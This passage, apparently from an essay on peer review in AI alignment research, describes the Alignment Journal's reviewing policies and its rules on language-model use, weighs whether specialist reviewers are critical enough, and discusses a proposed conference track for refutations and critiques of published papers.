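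Payment may attract experts who would otherwise decline, but the editors admit that it could make people less willing to review as a service, or lead outsiders to suspect that researchers are passing charitable money to one another. Some government employees and foreign students can't accept the money.

Editors also list manuscripts publicly so that researchers can volunteer to review them. This has a drawback for authors, because anyone who sees a manuscript disappear from the list without being published can guess that it was rejected. Authors may suggest reviewers too, but editors will typically invite no more than one of them. The founders plan to let reviewers know who the authors are. Authors will learn the reviewers' names by default if the journal accepts the paper, but not if it rejects it. After a rejection, authors may publish the review discussion without the reviewers' names.

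The Alignment Journal lets authors and reviewers use language models freely, but they remain responsible for what they submit. ICML 2026, by contrast, banned reviewers from using the models on some papers and, on the rest, let them use the models to understand the paper and polish their reviews but not to judge the paper. The journal is also developing two tools for its editors. One will flag errors in new submissions that an editor can easily check, and the other will suggest reviewers from other fields. If the editors commission an AI report on a paper, they expect to show it to reviewers only after the reviews are in, so that the reviewers don't all focus on the same complaints.

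MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on October 22 that the journal was open for submissions. Its homepage lists four manuscripts under review, for which the editors have found three of the nine reviewers they want. One founder has said they hope eventually to publish within about a month of submission, but not at first. It's too early to know whether the reviews will be better than a conference's, and a hiring committee may never have heard of the journal. The group would also have to choose the order carefully, because the journal is archival and authors can't publish the same work in another journal or conference afterwards. If the group publishes at ICML first, it can submit only a substantial extension to the journal, and adding proofs missing from the conference paper wouldn't be enough.

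### Whether specialists would be critical enough

Researchers who already accept that alignment matters may let a weak premise pass, as sympathetic readers did with Burns's method. A specialist in distribution shift has less reason to be generous and is more likely to know the older name for a phenomenon. Authors who send their work to people who share their concerns could avoid the reviewers they most need to convince. Several outsiders made a broader version of this complaint in the discussion of Krueger's argument, describing a community whose members mostly talk to one another and sometimes reinvent existing research.

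The journal's founders say they chose a journal over a conference partly because they want to draw strongly on reviewers from neighbouring disciplines. Its senior editors include Andrew Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist who studies deep learning, and Benjamin Van Roy, a reinforcement learning researcher at Stanford and Google DeepMind. But researchers who nominate themselves as reviewers will probably already follow the journal. The founders answer that editors will judge volunteers on their expertise, and that the bias is probably smaller than when authors suggest their own reviewers.

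Outsiders also miss things that specialists catch. Vanessa Kosoy, now a senior editor at the journal, was one of the alignment researchers who caught the overclaim in Turner's first post on power-seeking. A good panel for the later paper would have included one person who knew the alignment argument and another who knew reinforcement learning theory but didn't care about the argument. Because the journal will normally name the reviewers of accepted papers, readers can count how many came from outside the field. If the first few dozen papers have almost no outside reviewers, the objection will be hard to answer.

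### Correcting papers that pass review

Some flawed papers will be published however careful the reviewers are, and conferences have no good way to correct them. In a position paper, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that machine learning conferences should establish a "Refutations and Critiques" track for research that challenges earlier papers. Successful critiques would count as conference publications. As an example, the position paper includes a critique of a paper that ICLR selected for an oral presentation in 2025.

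Researchers would submit a negative result to this track because of its connection to an earlier paper, so reviewers would not count that connection against its novelty. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues would have had an obvious place to send their proof about Burns's method. More people might check published methods if they expected credit for it, and authors who expected those checks might word their claims more carefully.

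Reviewers of a critique would have to understand two papers and decide which is right, which is more work than an ordinary review. Rivals could also use the track to attack each other, or critics could target famous papers for attention while errors in less prominent ones went uncorrected. Publishing a reply from the original authors would reduce attacks between rivals. To reduce the focus on famous papers, organisers could favour critiques of results that other researchers rely on, whether or not the paper is famous.

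The track would be less useful when a paper is correct but people misuse it. The power-seeking theorem is correct, for example, but a short critique explaining why trained networks differ from optimal policies might still be worth publishing, if reviewers accepted critiques of a paper's relevance as well as its errors.

Alignment authors already have a partial substitute in the Alignment Journal, which says it wants more negative results, including counterexamples to claimed guarantees and refutations of published work. Its managing editors don't yet plan to accept replications of experiments, because they want to start with a narrow, theoretical scope. If the group finds that an earlier detector fails on reworded prompts, it could send the journal a proof that the method must fail, but it would still have to send a set of failed runs to a main track, a workshop or the forums.
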